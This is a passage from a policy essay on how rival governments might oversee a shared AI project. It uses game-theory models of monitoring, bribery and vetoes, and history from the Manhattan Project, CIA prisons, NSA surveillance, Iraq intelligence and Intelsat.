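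Suppose there are *n* members. Each gains a benefit *b* if anyone monitors the project, and monitoring costs a member *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A member that monitors is sure of getting *b* − *c*. A member that does not monitor gets *b* unless none of the others monitors either. If each member has a chance *q* of not monitoring, the chance that none of the others monitors is *q*^(*n*−1).

In the equilibrium where every member behaves the same way, each must find the two choices equally attractive. Otherwise they would all monitor or all stay away, and in either case it would pay one of them to switch. So *b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which simplifies to *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody monitors is *q*^*n*, or

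(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If monitoring costs a fifth of what it is worth to each member, *c*/*b* is 0.2. With two members, each monitors 80% of the time, and the chance that nobody monitors is 4%. With nine members, each monitors only 18% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 16%. Adding more members would raise it towards 20%. Each government's expected gain is *b* − *c* however many partners it has, the same as if it had paid for the monitoring itself.

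Laboratory groups have done better than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that it also became rarer for nobody to volunteer. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) offers one possible explanation, which is that some people want to be the one who helps. The experimenters gave everyone in a group except one person a $10 bonus, then asked whether anybody would give up part of theirs so that the person without a bonus could have some money too. The paper estimated that 15% to 36% of participants actively wanted to be the one who helped, depending on the cost and on whether donors received public recognition. Fewer did when helping cost $4 than when it cost $1.

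Governments may not behave like students in a laboratory, but some might also want to be the one that monitors, especially if it let them study the most advanced AI in the world. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* points out that somebody is also more likely to act when the damage from nobody acting is greater. If preventing an abuse were worth ten times as much to each member, *c*/*b* would fall to 0.02, and the chance that none of the nine looked would drop to about 1%.

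But Diekmann's formula assumes that anyone who looks will succeed. Free-riding does much more damage if each look has only a 30% chance of success, as in the worked example, and still costs a fifth of what detection is worth to each member. With two members, both always look, and the chance that at least one notices the abuse is 51%. With nine, each looks only about one time in six, and the chance falls to 37%. The nine would do best as a group if eight of them always looked, which would raise the chance to 94%, but any one of the eight could then save money by quietly stopping.

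*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) shows that overseers can fail to pay for a worthwhile audit even when they want the same thing. In its model, two legislative committees supervise an agency that knows how much of a project's cost is unavoidable, while the committees see only the total. Either committee can pay for an audit that might reveal the unavoidable part, and both learn the result. Suppose a fully reliable audit would cost 15 and be worth 10 to each committee. Neither would pay for it alone, even though it would be worth 20 to the two together.

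Better audits do not necessarily solve the problem. Gailmard finds that as audits become more reliable, two committees will skip worthwhile ones over a wider range of audit costs, because each has more to gain from the other's work. In some cases a slight improvement leads one committee to stop auditing, and the two end up worse off together than before. Governments with excellent tools for inspecting AI projects might therefore still inspect too little.

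Rivalry could solve this problem. Gailmard allows for benefits, such as good publicity, that go only to the overseer that does the work. If an audit brought a committee another 6 in such benefits, it would gain 16 and would be willing to pay 15. A rival government might gain much more than publicity. Its inspectors could learn how the system worked, and evidence of an abuse could give it leverage over whoever was responsible.

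That leverage might be worth most if the government kept the evidence to itself. Gailmard's committees always learn each other's findings, but rival governments would not always share theirs. A government that investigates for private benefit could therefore keep quiet about what it finds for the same reason.

The members could instead pay for a joint inspectorate out of their dues. That would stop them from leaving the work to each other, but they would again all depend on a single source. As a compromise, a joint inspectorate might do the routine work while each member kept the right to send its own inspectors.

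### Buying silence

A government that finds an abuse can agree to keep quiet in exchange for something it wants. The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. An owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker, but the worker can pay the supervisor to hide damaging evidence. The owner can prevent this by making an honest report worth more to the supervisor than the bribe. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later showed that dividing supervision between two regulators can make such deals harder, because each regulator has only part of the information and so less to trade.

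A joint project has no owner above the member governments to reward them for supervising honestly, so their fear of each other would have to motivate them instead. A member would report an abuse if it expected the abuse to harm it more than the lead state's offer for its silence would help it. If Canada expected an abuse to do it the equivalent of $1 billion in harm, a promise of computing time worth $2 billion could keep it quiet. The lead state would usually have plenty to offer, including computing power, early access to models and help with unrelated military or trade problems.

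Side deals would also reduce the board's ability to act more than the chance that the abuse came out. In the earlier example of nine members with separate sources, suppose each member that notices the abuse has a 50% chance of accepting a deal. There is still a 77% chance that at least one member notices and speaks up, but the chance that at least four do falls from 27% to about 3%. If five members noticed, the lead state could prevent a group of four from forming by making deals with only two of them.

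One defence against bribery is to have more members, since there would be more governments to pay and more people who might leak the deal. Madison similarly argued that large republics contain so many different interests that a majority will rarely unite to oppress the rest. But a larger membership makes free-riding worse, so the best size depends on whether neglect or bribery is the greater danger.

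Another defence, in the spirit of Laffont and Martimort, would be to give different members different things to inspect. One could check how computing power was used while another checked who had access to the models. This would prevent any single member from selling a complete cover-up, but it would also leave each with an incomplete picture of the abuse.

It is also unclear whether repeated dealings between overseers would help. Gailmard mentions them as a possible remedy for free-riding, since overseers who meet year after year can reward each other for doing their share, but they can also reward each other for ignoring abuses. If Britain ignored an American abuse this year, it might expect the United States to ignore a British one next year.

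### Vetoes and deadlock

Even if the members have found an abuse and everyone believes the evidence, they still have to agree on a response. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that all nine have votes and each independently supports a penalty with a probability of 80%. A penalty would then pass 91% of the time if it needed six votes, but only 13% of the time if it needed all nine. If the culprit were itself a member and always voted against, a penalty needing six votes would still pass 80% of the time, but one needing unanimity would never pass.

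Vetoes therefore prevent some abuses but protect others. According to Forethought's comparison with a project led by the United Nations, one weakness of the UN model is stalemate in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Madison had other doubts about vetoes. He considered giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature but worried that the executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions, and that the veto "might be perfidiously abused" on extraordinary ones.

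Both of Madison's worries apply here. A small ally might not dare to veto something the lead state badly wanted. A bolder government might veto a harmless training run until it received a trade concession, which would look like oversight but do nothing to prevent abuse.

How well the members can stop misuse of the project depends heavily on what happens when they cannot agree. If the project keeps running until the board votes to stop it, deadlock lets misuse continue. Forethought's plan instead keeps model weights locked until enough members agree to release them, so deadlock stops the misuse. The members could go further and make access to the models expire every month unless they renewed it. A nervous government would then only have to withhold its consent, which is easier than organising a vote against the United States.

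But deadlock would also stop legitimate work, including work the members might need urgently, such as defending their networks against an attack. A lead state that expected such emergencies would want a way to act without the board. It could then use that exception for abuses by describing them as emergencies.

### Abuses that rivals could live with

All these models depend on the overseers wanting to stop the abuse. The most fundamental objection to relying on rival governments is that they would have no wish to stop some abuses. Governments guard against losing to one another, but many of the worst uses of AI would harm citizens without harming any other government.

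Suppose the lead state used the project's models to read its own citizens' messages and identify people organising a strike. The other members would lose little or nothing. In the volunteer's dilemma, the benefit *b* of stopping the abuse would be smaller than the cost *c* of monitoring it, so no member would look, however many there were. If they all received the same tool, every government in the project would benefit at its citizens' expense.

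Deeks notes that the Five Eyes intelligence services divide the collection of electronic intelligence among themselves by region, and accepts that working with foreign states sometimes strengthens the US executive instead of restraining it. Madison saw a related danger in protecting minorities by setting up a power independent of society. He called this a "precarious security" because such a power might just as well side with the majority, or turn against everyone. To a citizen of the lead state, the foreign governments on the board would be such a power.

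One reply is that domestic repression can threaten other countries too. A leader who used AI to make elections meaningless would no longer have to worry about voters opposing a war, and would be harder for other governments to deal with. Neighbours would have good reason to prevent that. But governments have often been comfortable with friendly autocrats, so this reply is stronger for members that expect the leader to be hostile to them.

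A stronger reply is that laws, as well as strategic interests, shape what governments do. In the cases Deeks describes, foreign partners restrained American intelligence agencies partly because their own courts and statutes limited what they could help with. A British or German official might have no objection to an operation and still have to refuse. Through such laws, citizens' rights could restrain a joint project even when no government had a selfish reason to defend them.

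This works only while the partners' laws are stricter than the lead state's. Deeks expects foreign pressure to weaken if allies expand their own surveillance powers, as France did in 2015. That pressure also comes mostly from Western democracies. China would have a much stronger strategic reason than Canada to watch the United States, but Canadian law would probably do more to protect an American citizen's privacy. The governments with the strongest motive to watch may therefore not be the ones with the strongest legal reasons to object. A project might need both kinds, although admitting China would make it harder to agree on what counted as an abuse.

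A rival government that exposed the spying on strikers only to embarrass the lead state could still help the strikers, but the accusation would have to become public. A complaint in a closed board meeting would reach the other governments, which might not mind the spying, but it wouldn't reach the strikers or voters who might object.

Domestic overseers have some of the same weaknesses. Legislators neglect abuses that do not interest their constituents and may approve of surveillance that makes voters feel safer. Rival governments could still be better overseers when an abuse threatened another state or broke a partner's laws. But if every member wanted to use the shared system to identify journalists' sources, for example, and no member's law prevented it, rivalry would give none of them a reason to object.

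## Four secret programmes seen by domestic and foreign overseers

Governments might tolerate each other's abuses, and history can help show how often they have. In four American cases, domestic overseers and foreign governments or institutions both had some chance to learn what the US government was doing in secret and to object: the atomic bomb, the CIA's secret prisons, the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, and the intelligence on Iraq's supposed nuclear programme that helped to justify the 2003 invasion. These cases helped shape the present system of oversight, which would also cover a national AI project.

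### How the United States oversees secret programmes

Congress set up an intelligence committee in each chamber in the 1970s, after investigations exposed assassination plots and domestic spying. The president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities (Congressional Research Service, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, 2023). But for most activities, the agency involved decides what is significant enough to report.

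Covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, has stricter rules. The president must approve each operation in a written "finding" and notify the committees. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on each committee. After 180 days the president must open the finding to the full committees or explain why not.

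For other sensitive work, agencies sometimes brief only the four committee leaders, a custom no statute provides for. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 edition of the same guide, these briefings leave no written record, not even notes, so a senator who later suspected a lie would have little to check it against.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978, normally hears only the government's side when it considers a request for surveillance. To spy on one person, officials must normally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, instead let the court approve procedures for a year at a time, under which the agencies chose their own foreign targets.

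Inspectors general investigate agencies from inside the executive branch. In 2010 Congress created an office for one who covers all the intelligence agencies, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Employees can bring this inspector an "urgent concern", and the inspector has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. In 2019 such a complaint, about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, led to impeachment hearings. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) calls that a success story but adds that the process seldom works as intended.

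### The system in 2025 and 2026

Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. The judge declined to reinstate the inspectors general, reasoning that Trump could give notice and remove them again (Government Executive, 2025).

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, needs three members to do its work. Dismissals in early 2025 left it with one, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). A judge overturned the dismissals, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

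In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling greatly expanded presidential control of the bureaucracy (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy, with an exception*, 2026), but left open which lower-ranking officials Congress can still protect from dismissal (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). A president who wanted to keep inspectors out of a secret AI project would therefore have a fairly good chance of replacing them.

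Even inspectors who keep their jobs can struggle to get information. The current Intelligence Community Inspector General, Christopher Fox, told the House committee in June 2026 that agencies use "delay, deter, deny" tactics. Fox's *Statement for the Record* (2026) describes a contractor who looked up 159 people's security files without permission. Fox's office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, who stayed in the intelligence community for another 15 months after that. The law gives the office direct access to records and people, but Fox called this access "merely ornamental" without enforcement. Fox was asking Congress for more powers and so had a reason to stress the obstacles, but the delays are specific and dated.

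A complaint against the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, shows how slowly information can reach even the Gang of Eight. The complainant filed it in May 2025, but the group did not receive it until February 2026. According to the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), it alleged that officials restricted a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes and that an agency's lawyers failed to report a potential crime. When members asked for the underlying report, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege. The senior Democrats on the two committees called this unprecedented in a letter, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

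Newsday reported that Fox would not have judged the complaint urgent but sent it on out of respect for a predecessor's decision. Fox also called the underlying report the most sensitive ever to feature in such a complaint, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. But legislators cannot judge who is right without seeing the report.

In May 2026 the Senate committee's Republican majority voted down, nine to eight, an amendment by the Democratic senator Ron Wyden to restore whistleblower protections. It also refused to consider two amendments about classified activities that worried Wyden, saying they had missed a deadline. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Wyden calls the bill a "dramatic retreat" from oversight and says he recalls no similar refusal in more than 25 years on the committee.

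Most of the committee's Democrats nevertheless voted for the bill, and parts of it would strengthen oversight. It would give whistleblowers guidance on reaching Congress within seven days and bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on Americans. Agencies would also have to report any novel use of AI to the committees before deploying it, which would matter greatly for a national project.

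Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the court's existing orders stay in force until they expire, which the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, says will happen in March 2027. In April, the committee's chair and vice chair asked the government to publish the latest order within 15 days, but it had not done so by late June.

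Some overseers want the programme back without major changes. Jim Himes, the Democrat expected to chair the House committee, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took office, because that Congress would pass "a very different 702". *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), a critical account in a progressive magazine, calls Himes the intelligence community's strongest ally in Congress. He may be right about the programme's value. He also pressed Gabbard over the delayed complaint, so a legislator can support a secret programme and still object when information is kept from Congress.

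### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and Congress approved the money though hardly any of its members knew what it was for. The War Department hid its requests under vague headings in the army's budget. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about a large plant at Pasco, Washington. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to leave it alone, and Truman agreed.

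Stimson and colleagues told three House leaders about the bomb in February 1944 and four senators that June. Those seven made up 1.3% of Congress, close to the Gang of Eight's 1.5% today. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the project's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in May 1945. None of these legislators had a say in whether to use the bomb. Truman learned what the project was only after becoming president in April 1945.

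Britain had far more formal power. Under the Quebec Agreement, which Churchill and Roosevelt signed on 19 August 1943, neither country would use the bomb against a third party "without each other's consent" or share information about it with others unless both agreed. A Combined Policy Committee with American, British and Canadian members met in Washington to manage the partnership, and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed and built.

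Britain exercised its right to consent to the use of the bomb once. In the last days of June 1945 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for atomic work, asked Churchill to approve its use against Japan. Churchill initialled the request without taking it to the cabinet. The Combined Policy Committee's minutes record that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson gave the British government's agreement on 4 July, 12 days before the first test. Churchill later wrote that the decision to use the bomb was "never even an issue".

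Britain was also at war with Japan and wanted the war to end, so it had little motive to refuse. Its consent therefore does not show that it would have agreed to a use it opposed. But the case does show that a foreign check can depend on one person. Parliament knew nothing of the agreement, and Churchill kept most of the cabinet out of atomic matters, so he could give Britain's consent with just his initials.

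The Soviet Union was closer to a rival. It had no rights in the project, but it had spies there, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British mission. Moscow used the stolen designs to speed up work on its own bomb, and did not expose the American one or demand limits on it. A government that gains something valuable by watching a secret programme may prefer to keep quiet and copy it.

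After the war Congress created a much stronger overseer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and required officials to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase intelligence law uses today. The act also sharply restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries. Most members of Congress voted on it without knowing that the United States had made wartime promises to Britain.

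Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, told the Joint Committee about the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper objected strongly to a foreign government having a veto over American weapons. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, wrote in his diary that Vandenberg called the agreements "astounding" and "unthinkable". Vandenberg also warned that keeping them would damage the Marshall Plan in Congress, and Britain badly needed that aid. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto and received limited technical information under a new arrangement.

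Once domestic overseers learned of the foreign check, they removed it. Their complaint was reasonable, since Roosevelt had given another government power over American weapons without telling them. The smaller members of a joint AI project could lose their vetoes in the same way if those vetoes rested on a secret agreement between leaders. Ratifying the vetoes openly would make them safer, but the Senate might refuse.

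### CIA detention and interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them with methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The Senate committee's staff later examined more than six million pages of CIA records. They counted 119 detainees, at least 26 of whom did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. The committee released a long summary of their work in December 2014.

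The committee's leaders first heard about the interrogation methods in September 2002, after the CIA had begun using them. The other members did not learn of them until 6 September 2006, shortly before President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons. According to Fox's summary, the committee's staff found that some of the techniques were ineffective and abusive, and that the CIA had misrepresented them to policymakers and Congress. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and the committee's Republicans wrote a long dissent.

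Officials disagreed about whether the rules allowed such restricted briefings. Dennis Blair, a later director of national intelligence, told the committee that the programme was not a covert action, so notice should not have been limited to the Gang of Eight. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the public record was inconsistent on this.

Some foreign governments had agreed to host the prisons, so they knew about them much earlier than most of the Senate committee did. Several accepted large payments. This collusion counts against the idea that foreign partners will restrain each other, because the governments with the best information had helped make the abuse possible.

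Many of them later changed their minds. In *Foreign Constraints on the Trump Administration*, Deeks (2017) quotes the Senate study's finding that "pressure from the host government or public revelations" forced the CIA to move detainees out of every host country but one. By 2006, the agency had concluded that the programme was "stymied" and could collapse. Deeks takes this as a powerful example of smaller states constraining a much stronger one.

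Publicity and government pressure were hard to separate. After the *Washington Post* reported on prisons in eastern Europe in November 2005, one host demanded that the CIA close its site. Hosts became much less comfortable with the prisons once they were public. In the United States, Congress also banned cruel treatment of detainees in December 2005, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2006 that basic protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The CIA took in two more detainees after Bush's announcement, and the programme formally ended only with President Obama's order of January 2009.

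Foreign courts were more willing than American ones to examine what had happened. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, was the victim of mistaken identity. Macedonian officers seized him in 2003 and handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan and held him for months. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it might have revealed state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour and ordered Macedonia to pay compensation.

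In 2014, nearly 11 years after a CIA site in Poland closed, the same court found that Poland had violated the rights of two men held there. A British court forced the publication of what British officials had known about the treatment of a detainee in CIA custody, and Italian judges convicted 23 Americans in their absence over a kidnapping in Milan.

These rulings punished the partners more than the CIA. Macedonia and Poland owed the compensation, while the convicted Americans mainly lost the freedom to travel. Deeks argues that such cases still constrained the United States by making its partners more cautious. Deeks calls this an "observer effect", in which governments change a policy because they expect a court to look at it. The Trump administration considered reopening secret prisons in 2017 but dropped the idea, and Deeks thought one likely reason was the difficulty of finding another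 willing host.

Partners could also be deceived or fail to check. A government's refusal to allow renditions through its territory was a weak safeguard when it could not see who was on the aircraft. Britain had refused, and its ministers assured Parliament that no rendition flights had passed through. In 2008 the foreign secretary had to correct this after American officials disclosed that two flights carrying detainees had stopped on the British island of Diego Garcia in 2002.

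### NSA surveillance

From 2006 the surveillance court repeatedly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect the records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. NSA analysts could search them only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism.

For more than two and a half years, the court did not know how the system worked. In January 2009 the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been comparing new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard. According to Deeks, a senior intelligence lawyer later explained that the NSA had described the system inaccurately to the court largely because nobody at the agency fully understood it. The court then imposed tighter controls, but it depended on the government to report its own mistakes. In 2011 the court found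 another serious misstatement, about the collection of Americans' internet communications.

Congress had similar difficulties. Wyden, who was already on the Senate committee, called two early newspaper stories about NSA programmes "real wakeup calls". Justin Amash, a member of the House, said he had to guess what to ask, such as whether the government had a moon base. The committees' small staffs also had to oversee an intelligence budget that Deeks puts at about $52 billion in 2013.

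Wyden eventually learned about the bulk collection of telephone records, but the rules on classified information barred him from telling the public. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not publicly correct it. Voters found out three months later, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave documents to journalists.

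The leaks also showed that the NSA had spied on friendly leaders. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, cancelled a state visit to Washington in September 2013, and Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, confronted Obama the following month. In January 2014 Obama announced that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close friends and allies without a compelling national security purpose. According to later press reports, the CIA also suspended its spying on allied governments in western Europe. Deeks sees these decisions as self-restraint, prompted in notable part by allies' public criticism.

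Merkel and Rousseff had a strong personal motive to object, and Obama's promise protected leaders like them first. A directive issued the same day extended some privacy safeguards to ordinary foreigners, but large-scale surveillance of foreigners abroad continued under Section 702. German ministers objected to being watched, but a parliamentary inquiry in Berlin later established that their own foreign intelligence service had used NSA search terms against European targets and had itself spied on allies.

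Germany's Constitutional Court eventually went further than German ministers had. In 2020 it ruled, in a case brought by reporters and press freedom groups, that the privacy rights in Germany's constitution also protect foreigners abroad from German surveillance.

For Americans, the main change came from their own institutions. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of telephone records, and Congress ended it a month later with the USA Freedom Act. The act also let outside lawyers argue against the government in important cases before the surveillance court, and required the government to publish or summarise the court's significant opinions. Congress probably would not have done any of this without Snowden, but foreign governments had not revealed the telephone programme or made ending it their main demand.

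### Iraq's alleged nuclear programme

Here the overseers had to test a secret claim about another country's programme. In autumn 2002 the Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding the nuclear weapons programme that UN inspectors had dismantled in the 1990s. Senators on the intelligence committee found that the agencies had not produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, and asked for one. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks.

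The classified estimate of October 2002 said that Iraq was restarting its programme, but it included dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a nuclear weapons programme and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The shorter public version left out most of this disagreement.

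Every member of Congress could read the classified version in a secure room, but press accounts later suggested that only a handful of senators had read past the summary. Congress authorised the use of force within two weeks, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Members had the information they needed to ask harder questions, but most lacked the motive, with an election less than a month away and the attacks of September 2001 still recent.

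The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, returned to Iraq in November 2002. The following month the State Department said publicly that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and the United States supplied it about seven weeks later, in February 2003. The evidence was letters and agreements that had reached the American embassy in Rome through an Italian journalist. The IAEA's staff soon found gross errors in them. One letter had the signature of a minister who had left office years before.

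On 7 March the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told an open meeting of the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". He also reported that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign, in 218 inspections at 141 sites, that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

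The IAEA was much better informed than Congress, and it had a reason to investigate carefully because its reputation depended on being right. But it could not stop the war, and neither could the governments that opposed the invasion in the Security Council.

An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau had suspected the forgery months before the IAEA did, and had questioned the documents in messages to colleagues. The analyst's warning stayed within the agencies, whereas ElBaradei could speak publicly. American officials discovered the problem despite classification, but classification kept legislators and voters from hearing about it before the war.

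The Senate committee published its own investigation in July 2004. It found that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. This oversight was serious and largely bipartisan, but it came more than a year too late to affect the decision to invade.

### Prompts and substitutes

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has also worked as a White House national security lawyer, has made the fullest case that foreigners help to restrain the American executive. Deeks distinguishes two ways they do this. An "external prompt" leads domestic overseers to act, as when a foreign court's judgment gives Congress new facts or an ally's complaint brings the State Department into a debate that intelligence officials had kept to themselves. An "external check" limits the executive directly, whether or not Congress or American courts act. For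 example, a host government might close a secret prison on its territory.

Some of these checks operate quietly between intelligence services. Deeks (2016), in *Intelligence Services, Peer Constraints, and the Law*, describes how German officials gave the United States a suspected terrorist's telephone number and the address of a café he used. The United States reportedly used the information to kill the man, a German citizen, in a drone strike. German agencies have since shared information on the condition that American officials may use it to arrest a suspect but not to kill one.

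In this account, allies have advantages as overseers because they understand intelligence work far better than most legislators and can object without revealing the secret. Deeks (2019) adds in *Secret Reason-Giving* that the executive often has to justify its secret decisions to allies, which may improve those decisions. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks borrows the legal scholar David Pozen's distinction between "deep" secrets, known only to a small group of similar officials, and "shallow" ones, known to more people of more kinds. Bringing in allies makes a secret shallower. A joint AI project would do this on a large scale, since officials from several governments would at least know that the programme existed.

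Deeks argues that allies can supplement other forms of oversight but cannot replace them, and that the constraints they impose are "real, though modest". These constraints last only as long as the United States needs the ally's help. The countries best placed to impose limits may themselves need help from services that care little about human rights. Much of the evidence is classified, so Deeks calls the conclusions tentative.

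Foreign checks can also conflict with democracy. When German law limits an American operation, American voters have had no say in the limit and might reject the reasons for it. The senators of 1947 made much the same complaint. Deeks accepts that foreign pressure is therefore not necessarily good for democracy overall, even when it has an effect similar to that of a domestic check.

Deeks observes that states often keep quiet when they discover another country spying on them, because admitting it would reveal weakness. This counts against relying on rivals in particular. Individual victims have many more reasons to speak. Much of the litigation Deeks describes began with people such as El-Masri, who had no secrets of their own to protect.

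### What set the foreign checks in motion

The foreign overseers in these cases learned what they knew in very different ways.

| Programme | How foreign overseers learned of it | What they did | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Britain was a partner | Britain consented to its use | None |
| CIA prisons | Host governments took part; courts relied largely on victims and public investigations | Hosts closed sites; courts ruled against CIA partners | The CIA ran short of places to hold detainees |
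| NSA surveillance | Snowden's leaks | Germany and Brazil protested | New limits on spying on allied leaders |
| Iraq intelligence | The IAEA had a legal mandate and asked for the documents | The IAEA exposed the forgery | None in time to stop the war |

Britain and the IAEA had formal rights to information and did not depend on leaks, but neither changed what the United States did. Foreign pressure had its clearest effects on the CIA and the NSA, and in both cases much of that pressure followed press reports. Host governments already knew about the CIA's prisons, but publicity made the prisons a political and legal problem for them at home, where voters, opposition parties and courts could respond.

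This weakens the idea that foreign governments could take the place of a free press. Journalists, victims and judges in several countries restrained both governments, and much of what they did looks like one government restraining the other. A joint AI project might reproduce some of that restraint if its members kept open courts and a free press at home and people with complaints could reach them. It would lose much of that restraint if the members' officials could settle every dispute in a closed meeting.

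The German conditions on sharing information were an exception because they worked between agencies, though they followed a strike that had become public. Some hosts may also have asked the CIA to leave before any newspaper found out. The Senate study's published summary omits the names of countries and many dates, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

Domestic overseers usually acted late, but they made the broader changes. After the CIA's abuses became public, Congress first banned cruel treatment and then, in 2015, limited all government interrogators to the methods in a published army manual. The Iraq failure and the attacks of 2001 led to a 2004 law that reorganised the intelligence agencies and required standards for their analysis. Foreign governments could refuse to take part in an American programme but could not change the law governing it.

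These reforms also apply to programmes that no foreign government knows about, and to the treatment of Americans, which foreign governments have less reason to care about. But a later Congress or president can undo them. The weakening of inspectors and oversight boards since 2025 would matter less if foreign partners were still watching. Domestic and foreign oversight are most useful together when they fail for different reasons.

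### The limits of four cases

All four programmes eventually became public, which is why their records are available. The selection therefore leaves out any abuse that stayed secret because every overseer, domestic and foreign, ignored it. It also leaves out operations that a committee chair stopped with a private warning, and those that officials never proposed because they expected an ally to refuse. Historians might one day find many examples of either, so it is hard to say whether the selection favours domestic or foreign overseers.

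All four also involve one very powerful country with independent courts and a largely free press. They therefore provide no direct evidence of how foreign partners would restrain a country such as China, where domestic oversight would be weaker but partners might also have less access. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of foreign pressure from other causes, such as the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling or the public anger after Snowden's leaks.

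Most importantly, the foreign overseers were mainly allies. Britain, Germany and Poland had reasons to protect their relationship with Washington that a rival might not share. The IAEA's inspectors were international officials, not delegates of a competing state. The Soviet Union came closest to being a rival with inside access, but it was stealing secrets, so it had no right to object and strong reasons to hide what it knew. A Chinese delegation with a formal seat in an American-led project would have different rights and incentives, and these four cases don't show how it would act.

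## Rival governments inside one organisation

Rival governments have held formal seats in the same organisation. In the 1950s, officers from communist and Western-backed delegations inspected the same ports and airfields. From 1996, Russia, China and the United States sat on the committee that approved Iraq's purchases. The five cases in this section show how governments have used such rights, starting with an organisation that members formed willingly to build a new technology.

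### Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an organisation through which dozens of countries owned a communications satellite network. The network covered the world in time to broadcast the moon landing, twelve years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The United States had a long lead in communications satellites and could have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and agree on radio frequencies.

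Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which gave the United States about 61%. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but that does not fit this minimum.) An American company, Comsat, cast the American votes and also managed the whole system, so the other members were supervising a manager that could outvote them.

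Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. The western Europeans had about 30.5% of the votes, so together they could block these decisions. But for some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them. If those three sided with the United States, a united Europe could delay this second group of decisions for 60 days but could not block them.

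Members had free access to the organisation's inventions and technical data, so they were well informed. They also had a commercial motive to object, because American firms won most of the early contracts and Comsat had strong reasons to protect its position.

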